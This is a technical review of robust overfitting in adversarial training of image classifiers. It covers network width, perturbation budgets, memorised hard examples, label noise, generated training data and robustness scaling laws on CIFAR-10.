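Fitting the training set too closely does not seem to be the whole problem, because larger networks fit more easily and yet can have lower robust test error. Rice and colleagues varied the width of a 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Doubling the width factor from the usual 10 to 20 reduced the lowest robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. The wider network still overfitted, but its error rose 7.0 points from its lowest value to its final one, compared with 8.2 points for the narrower network.

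In this comparison, wider networks have lower robust error, so the answer to the title question of *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) is yes. Robust error alone doesn't show whether they make fewer mistakes on unaltered images or change fewer of their predictions under attack.

As network width increased across the full range, robust test error at the end of training fell, rose, then fell again, a pattern called double descent. In ordinary training, the peak usually comes near the size at which a network is barely large enough to fit the training set. Here it came at a size well below that needed to fit the training set robustly, and the largest networks were on the second descent.

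Longer training can produce a second descent too. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate for far longer than usual. In a large network (width factor 5), robust test error fell, rose, and fell again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell. This experiment suggests that, for large networks, robust overfitting is the middle stage of double descent, whereas Rice and colleagues had regarded the two as separate phenomena. Waiting for the second descent takes about five times the usual training length, so stopping early uses much less compute.

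### Whether the gap widens with the budget

Robust overfitting gets worse as the perturbation budget grows, at least up to the usual budget. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10/255 and tested each network at its own training budget. Robust test accuracy clearly declined late in training at large budgets but not at small ones.

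Dong, Liu and Shang found the same dependence on the budget with a wide residual network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, compared budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8/255 and found that the late drop in test accuracy became steeper with each increase. Both papers plot the effect as curves but don't give numbers for its size.

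In the SVHN results of Rice and colleagues, the same architecture overfitted by 1.2 points at an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5 and by 6.6 points at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ℓ∞ budget allows changes more than three times as large in ℓ2 norm. The comparison is rough because the two attackers also perturb images in different ways.

All these experiments measure the late rise in test error, which is only part of the gap. In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images, with ten runs at each perturbation budget, and plotted the whole difference between training and test accuracy against the budget. In many cases the curve was concave, meaning that each equal increase in the budget added less to the gap than the one before, or reduced it more. Making the networks wider or deeper did not sharply increase the gap.

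This is weak evidence about large budgets, because Chu used only a single-step attack. Chu also found a larger gap for images with 196 pixels than for images with 3,136, but the number of pixels may not be the cause. Enlarging images to four times as many pixels roughly doubles the ℓ2 distances between them, so the same ℓ2 budget becomes smaller relative to those distances.

Weak attacks are not a concern for logistic regression, where the worst perturbation has a closed form. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, studied adversarial training on several computers that each hold part of the data and average their weights with their neighbours. For convex losses and a constant step size η, they proved that the expected gap in robust loss after T steps is at most

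$$2A\eta T\Big(Br+\frac{A}{n}\Big),$$

where n is the total number of training examples. A limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and B limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. In simulations with 100 training examples of 200 input values each, and 10% of the labels flipped, the gap did grow with both the budget and the number of steps.

More data reduces the bound's A/n term but not its Br term, so the bound doesn't shrink to zero however many examples there are. But in the Gaussian example, the gap at a budget of 2 fell to 0.08 points with 10,000 training examples. The bound therefore gives a reason to stop early when the budget is large, but it can greatly overestimate the gap on large datasets.

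The gap cannot keep growing with the budget. On CIFAR-10, the grey-image attack guarantees a robust training error of at least 90% at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5 or more, so the gap there is at most 10 points. The gap can also vanish at much smaller budgets if training stalls. For example, a network that gives every image the same label has no gap but is useless, because its robust error is 90% on both the training and test images. Comparing gaps across budgets is therefore only informative alongside the robust training error at each budget.

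### Hard examples that the network memorises

One explanation for robust overfitting is that the network memorises training images it cannot learn any other way. Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They called the top 10,000 "hard" and the bottom 10,000 "easy".

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust training accuracy on the hard images began to rise when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, and robust test accuracy began to fall rapidly. Accuracy on the easy images hardly changed, so the late improvement on the training set came mostly from hard images. In ordinary training, test accuracy declined only slightly after the learning rate dropped.

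To check whether the hard images caused the decline, Lee and colleagues removed them at epoch 100 and continued training on the rest:

| Images used after epoch 100 | Ordinary test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |

Removing a fifth of the training images thus raised robust test accuracy by 1.56 points, provided they were the hard ones. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.49 points, so the hard images do contain information that helps there. The gain in robust accuracy was smaller at smaller perturbation budgets, and removing more than about 20% of the images began to reduce it.

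Training on only one of the two groups makes the contrast much clearer:

| Training images | Ordinary training: ordinary test accuracy | Adversarial training: ordinary test accuracy | Adversarial training: robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hard images are almost as useful as the easy ones for ordinary training, but adversarial training on the hard images alone gives accuracy close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

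In another test, Lee and colleagues trained one network on all the images and another without the 5,000 hardest. On those 5,000 images, the first network reached up to 100% robust accuracy and the second reached 0%. Part of this gap comes from how they chose the images rather than from memorisation. An image ranks as hard because networks have trouble getting it right, so a network that has never seen it is likely to get it wrong.

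The next experiment doesn't have this weakness. Randomizing the labels of the 5,000 hardest images left robust test accuracy about the same, but randomizing the labels of the 5,000 easiest images reduced it. The correct labels of the hardest images apparently helped robustness on new images no more than random labels did.

A simple calculation suggests why the budget matters so much. Suppose a linear classifier with weights of length 1 uses the logistic loss. The slope of the loss at an example determines how strongly that example pulls on the weights. It is 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the example's distance from the boundary on the correct side. An attack with a budget of 1 reduces z by 1:

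| Example | Slope without an attack | Slope under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, at distance 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Easy, at distance 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The attack adds 0.23 to the pull of the hard example and 0.03 to that of the easy one. Lee and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the distances, the difference between hard and easy examples grows with the perturbation budget.

They also prove that adding hard examples reduces robust test accuracy in a model where those examples have an extra input value that the classifier can use only to memorise them. This theorem is weaker than the experiments. The extra value is zero for normal examples, so adding hard examples only shrinks the weight on the useful input value. If the classifier has no constant term, this doesn't change any prediction on normal examples.

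### Examples with a small loss

Yu, Han and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since they attribute robust overfitting to training examples with a small loss. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, they left out examples whose loss under attack was below a threshold, and robust overfitting disappeared. When they instead removed large-loss examples at about epoch 100, the network still overfitted substantially.

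But an image with a small loss late in training may still have been hard to fit. Yu, Han and colleagues separated images whose loss was already small before the learning rate dropped from those whose loss became small only afterwards. Robust overfitting came mainly from the latter. The network had not yet fitted these images by epoch 100, which is also when Lee and colleagues' network began to fit its hard images, so both teams may have observed the same process.

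Removing large-loss images did not stop overfitting, but this is also compatible with the 1.56-point gain from removing hard images, since a gain of that size can leave plenty of overfitting. Once the hardest images are gone, the network can then memorise moderately hard ones.

Leaving out small-loss examples works like early stopping for individual images, because an image stops affecting the weights as soon as the network fits it well. But training then uses fewer images, so Yu, Han and colleagues proposed keeping these images and raising their loss, either by rescaling it or by perturbing the weights. They report that both versions eliminate robust overfitting and improve robustness.

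### Labels that no longer suit the perturbed images

Adversarial training gives a perturbed image the same label as the original. Dong, Liu and Shang argue that this creates label noise. If a perturbation lowers the true probability of the original label from 100% to 90%, a label drawn from the true probabilities would differ from the original 10% of the time. If this happens to every training image, keeping the original labels has the same effect as mislabelling 10% of the training set.

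They prove a lower bound on this noise for a one-step ℓ2 attack on the ideal classifier. Let q be the average probability that the ideal classifier gives to the assigned labels of the unaltered images. Then, with high probability,

$$\text{label noise}\ \ge\ \frac r2\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\;-\;\frac{r^2}{4}\,\sigma_M\;-\;\text{a sampling error}.$$

Here L bounds how steeply the probability of the assigned label changes with the image, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability within the ball. The sampling error shrinks as the training set grows.

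According to Dong, Liu and Shang, this explains why robust overfitting depends on both the budget and the quality of the data. The bound supports this only for small budgets. Beyond r = (1 − q)σ_m/(Lσ_M), the r² term makes the bound fall until it becomes negative and no longer guarantees any noise. The theorem also assumes that the probability of the assigned label curves upwards in every direction around each image. This is impossible where that probability is 100%, so the theorem doesn't cover images with certain labels.

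Their experiments support the idea more directly. They used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on these fixed images with standard training. The new network clearly overfitted at larger budgets such as 16/255, but not when trained on unaltered images. This kind of overfitting therefore doesn't require an attack that adapts to the network during training.

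Perturbing the images with random Gaussian noise did not cause overfitting either, even at a budget of 80/255. This large budget was chosen to make the test error comparable to that of the adversarially perturbed images, so the difference in overfitting isn't simply due to one task being harder overall. The proposed explanation is that adversarial perturbations push an image towards another label, whereas random noise does not.

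The experiment on data quality is harder to interpret. Dong, Liu and Shang used several networks to estimate the probability of each image's assigned label, then trained only on the images with the highest probabilities. Robust overfitting at 8/255 weakened as the quality of the images increased. But images with low probabilities are also likely to be hard, so both explanations predict this result.

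The two explanations may describe the same images. If an image is ambiguous, a small perturbation can make its label unsuitable, and the network can fit that label only by memorising it. The random-label experiment of Lee and colleagues fits this account well, because it suggests that the labels of the hardest images behave like noise in adversarial training. The theorem on unlearnable examples shows that memorising even a few such images can be harmful in a simplified network.

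The success of a remedy doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the proposed remedies are so similar:

- Lee and colleagues used label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the assigned label to the other labels. Applying it only to hard images raised robust accuracy about as much as removing them, with a smaller loss of ordinary accuracy. Their final method smooths each label in proportion to the difficulty of the image.
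- Dong, Liu and Shang replaced the assigned labels with the probabilities predicted by an adversarially trained network, after adjusting how confident those predictions were. They report consistent improvements across networks and datasets.
- Dong and colleagues blame excessive memorisation of labels that give one class a probability of 100%. According to Lee and colleagues, their remedy trains on a running average of the network's own predictions.

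All of these methods reduce the network's confidence on images it would otherwise have to memorise. They would help whether the problem came from the images' difficulty or their labels.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting. It occurs when training uses a single-step attack, which takes much less compute than PGD. At some point the network suddenly learns to withstand that attack while remaining vulnerable to stronger ones. Its training error under the single-step attack is then low, but it has not robustly fit even the training images. In robust overfitting, the network withstands the training attack on the training images but fails against the same attack on new ones.

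This difference makes catastrophic overfitting easy to detect. Rice and colleagues point out that running PGD on a batch of training images is enough to reveal it. Robust overfitting doesn't show up on the training set, so detecting it requires held-out images.

The same network can suffer from either catastrophic or robust overfitting, depending on the settings. When Rice and colleagues trained with a single step of 10/255 at a budget of 8/255, the network eventually overfitted catastrophically. Reducing the step to 7/255 prevented this, but robust overfitting still raised the robust test error by 6.1 points. With a different learning-rate schedule and only 50 epochs, single-step training finished with a robust test error of 53.2%, close to the lowest error of the longer run. The number of epochs had to be well chosen, because more training brought robust overfitting back.

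*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) links the onset of catastrophic overfitting to perturbed training images that fail to mislead the network. In one run at a budget of 16/255, the collapse came in the ninth epoch. Preventing the attack from generating such images also prevented the collapse. Lin nevertheless argues that in ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting alike, networks memorise particular training patterns too strongly. For robust overfitting, this agrees with the experiments on hard images, but it doesn't explain why overfitting develops gradually with PGD and suddenly with a single-step attack.

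## Evidence from more data and larger models

If the gap between robust training and robust test error comes from too few training images, more images should close it. Adding data does narrow the gap and considerably raises robust test accuracy. But robust training accuracy falls at the same time, so the most robust networks are probably far from fitting their training sets robustly.

### Unlabelled photographs

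Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of which CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset. They call their method robust self-training:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled images.
2. Use this network to label the new photographs.
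3. Train a second network on all the images with a robust loss, here TRADES.

The first network doesn't have to be robust, because it only labels unaltered photographs. At a budget of 8/255, the second network had a robust test accuracy of 62.5% under the strongest PGD attack Carmon and colleagues tried, compared with 55.4% for a published TRADES network. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. RobustBench lists the same network at 59.53% under AutoAttack, so PGD missed about three points of error. When they used ordinary training for the second network too, its accuracy was 96.4% on unaltered images and zero under attack.

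Extra training images improve robustness almost as much without labels as with them. On SVHN at 4/255, adding 531,000 images without labels raised robust test accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) likewise reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

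The first 100,000 extra photographs gave about half the gain of all 500,000, though Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning problems make this trend hard to assess. Test performance improved, but their main text doesn't give robust training accuracy, so these results don't show how far the gap between training and test robustness closed.

### Generated images

The extra images can be synthetic. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, generated them with a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise from random pixels. For CIFAR-10, the model was trained only on CIFAR-10 images.

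They trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES at 8/255 for 400 epochs, with different numbers of generated images. An epoch always meant 50,000 images, so a larger dataset did not mean longer training. The table gives robust test accuracy under AutoAttack, first for the network they selected by early stopping and then for the final one:

| Generated images | With early stopping | End of training |
|---|---|---|
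| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting disappears with about 500,000 generated images. More data also improves the early-stopped network by 10 points, so it does more than prevent overfitting.

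Without generated images, the training loss approached zero in the last epochs. As more were added, robust training accuracy fell while test accuracy rose. Wang and colleagues plot these training accuracies but give only one figure for the gap between training and test accuracy, "nearly 60%" without generated images. That is slightly too high. The final robust test accuracy under PGD was 46.5%, so the gap could be at most 53.5 points.

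One reason for the lower training accuracy may be that the network trained on each original photograph less often. In these runs, original photographs made up 30% of each batch, so the network trained on each one about 120 times instead of 400. It also had to fit many more perturbation balls.

The gains flatten after 500,000 images, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. Training length also matters. Training for 400 epochs draws only 14 million generated images in total, so most of a set of 50 million is never used. With 20 million generated images and a larger batch size, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the final robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it from 44.9% to 44.6%.

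Robust accuracy also improves with the quality of the generated images. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. With a million generated images, robust accuracy was 57.8% at an FID of 35.5 and 63.4% at an FID of 1.8.

These results complicate the claim that CIFAR-10 is too small. In the Gaussian model of the sample-complexity theorem, no learning method can make up for missing examples. On CIFAR-10, a larger network trained with 50 million generated images reached 70.69%, and all of its information about the classes came from the original 50,000 photographs. Those photographs evidently contain much more useful information than adversarial training extracts from them directly. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) extracts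 it in another way, improving robustness by training a classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model.

### A scaling law for robust accuracy

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how far this approach can go. They trained eight residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. They trained each network with TRADES at 8/255, using nearly every image only once.

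A network that trains on each image only once has almost no opportunity to memorise it. The network computes its loss on an image before learning from it, so the average training loss is close to the loss on new generated images. This procedure nearly eliminates the gap between the two losses, and a robust fit to the training images is no longer the aim.

For a network with N parameters, trained on D images from a generator with FID F, their main fitted law is

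$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

L is the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 test images under a 40-step PGD attack. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither reduces the third. A worse generator increases the third term and reduces the second, so adding more of its images helps less.

A straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496L, converts the loss to robust accuracy. Together, the two formulas give these predictions:

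| Parameters | Images | FID | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million | 500 million | 1.65 | 74% |
| 3.66 billion | 5 billion | 1.65 | 78% |
| 36.6 billion | 50 billion | 1.65 | 80% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 90% |

The first row describes the best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, which reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. Accuracy tends to be about a percentage point lower under AutoAttack than under their PGD attack, so the prediction is good. Computation increases 100-fold in each of the next two rows. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors, even with unlimited perfect data.

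The 90% ceiling is much less certain than the predictions for networks of realistic size. It corresponds to a loss of 0.48, far below the roughly 0.73 that the formula gives for even the largest fitted run with the best generator. A second version of the law, with a different formula for data quality, has a minimum loss of 0.52, which corresponds to a ceiling of 87%.

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible. Yang and colleagues trained a network on the test images too, and it was robust on nearly all of them. Since such a classifier exists, the ceiling is on what this kind of training can learn from other images.

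The study also found that, for high-quality data, the best use of extra computation is to increase the number of parameters and images at about the same rate, rather than only enlarging the network. With the same training computation as Wang and colleagues' 267-million-parameter network, a 79-million-parameter network did better, at 71.59%, because it trained on more images.

Added data also makes the networks less overparameterised. A WRN-28-10 has 36 million parameters, or 720 for each original CIFAR-10 image. The network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy has about 1.2 parameters for each distinct generated image in its training set. The strongest results thus come from networks with few parameters per example, while most theory of robust fitting assumes many.

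### Attacks that change what people see

AutoAttack fooled the network with 73.71% robust accuracy on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions of these images, then the originals, to find out whether people would do better. GPT-4 also classified the altered versions.

The three people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly on average. If they had also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the altered images as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly show the labelled class. An image counted as valid if two of the four classifiers gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Excluding invalid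 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

Bartoldson and colleagues see the human figure of about 90% as support for their predicted ceiling, but the match could be a coincidence. Their human accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, which implies that the three people misread more than a tenth of the originals. Roughly a third of their errors would therefore have occurred without an attack. The attack also targeted the network, not the people, and three colleagues are a very small sample. The invalid images are still good evidence that a budget of 8/255 can sometimes change what a picture shows.

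**This problem can only grow with the budget.** Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so an attacker who can turn an image into another class at the smaller budget can also do so at the larger one, and can do the same to more images. Robust error still counts only the original label as correct, so a classifier that recognises a dog in a heavily altered picture of a horse is marked wrong.

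Even when the training images of different classes are separated, a large perturbation can make a horse look like a dog without bringing the image close, pixel by pixel, to any dog photograph in the training set. A network could still reach zero robust training error by labelling that image "horse", but it would have to memorise a label that a person would reject. At large budgets, a robust fit can therefore conflict with learning what the classes look like.

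### A different training target at 16/255

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this conflict on CIFAR-10. In their view, some perturbations at 16/255 leave the apparent class unchanged and others partly change it. At 32/255, they find that attacks often change the class completely. Low-contrast pictures change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones.

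Their method doesn't always require the original label. Training starts with a budget of 4/255, which later rises steadily to 16/255. Up to 12/255, the network learns to give the same prediction for the altered and unaltered versions of an image, much as in TRADES. Above 12/255, training alternates between two kinds of update:

- **For perturbations that may change the class**, the attack first finds a perturbation δ̂ at a reference budget of at least 16/255, then clips it to the current budget. The target for the clipped version is a mixture of two predictions, α·f(x) + (1 − α)·f(x + δ̂).
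- **For perturbations that should preserve the class**, the attack raises the loss while keeping the altered image perceptually similar to the original. It measures similarity by comparing a network's internal responses to the two images. The target is the prediction for the unaltered image.

Suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 90% on the original image and 10% on the version with the larger perturbation. With α = 0.75, the target probability for "frog" is 70%. This lets the network become less certain as the frog begins to look like a deer. But the target relies on the network's own predictions instead of a person's judgement, so errors in those predictions can make the target wrong.

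The next table compares this method with ordinary training on a ResNet-18 at large budgets. The last column gives accuracy under GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack with 100 steps.

| Method | Training budget | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| Standard adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
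| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| Changed target | Up to 16/255 | 80.2% | 50.9% | 22.7% |

Doubling the perturbation budget used in training made TRADES perform worse, even against attacks at the larger budget. Possible causes include conflicting labels and the optimisation problems that stall training at large budgets.

Standard adversarial training at 16/255 did best at that budget by the strict definition of robustness, but it lost 16 points of accuracy on unaltered images. Changing the target avoids most of that loss but reduces strict robustness somewhat. When Addepalli and colleagues removed both special treatments from their method, accuracy under the GAMA attack rose from 22.7% to 24.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80.2% to 77.2%.

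Their best CIFAR-10 network, a larger WRN-34-10, had a robust test accuracy under AutoAttack of 58.04% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 26.57% at 16/255. The strongest earlier method they compared against had 56.17% and 23.11% with the same architecture.

Addepalli and colleagues argue that gradient-free attacks are a fairer test at 16/255, because gradient-based attacks on a robust network tend to change an image's apparent class. Their best network's accuracy was 35.31% under two gradient-free attacks. Some of the difference from 26.57% may come from images that really changed class, but gradient-free attacks may also miss harmful perturbations. It is hard to tell these explanations apart without people to label the images. The method's advantage was larger on high-contrast images, which fits the first explanation.

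### Comparing the records

The 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues was the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 when they published it in 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks from July 2026, gives a range of only 27% to 64% for its CIFAR-10 networks at that budget, so its selection leaves out the strongest ones and cannot settle who holds the record now. For ImageNet at 4/255, its range is 26% to 64%. The table gives leading results under AutoAttack:

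| Dataset and budget | Source | Robust test accuracy | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 16/255 | Addepalli and colleagues | 26.57% | 85.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | *VanillaBench* | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | *VanillaBench* | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The first two rows differ by 47 points, but the budget is only one reason. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a much larger network and hundreds of millions of generated images, whereas Addepalli and colleagues used no extra data. Doubling the attack budget lowered the accuracy of Addepalli and colleagues' network by 31.5 points. That drop measures one network's vulnerability to a stronger attack, not the best accuracy that training at 16/255 could achieve.

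The causes of progress at 8/255 are also hard to separate. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, generated data alone added 10 points with the network and training length fixed, and longer training then added about 3.5. Their larger network added another 3.5 with the same 50 million generated images, but it also trained for more epochs and with a different batch size.

None of the four *VanillaBench* categories uses a budget of 16/255, and the ℓ∞ results of Wang and colleagues and of Bartoldson and colleagues are all at 8/255. The 26.57% from 2022 is therefore dated and is not known to be a limit. A direct test would be to train the same network at 16/255 with increasing amounts of generated data, report robust accuracy on both the training and test sets, and have people check which altered images still show their original class.
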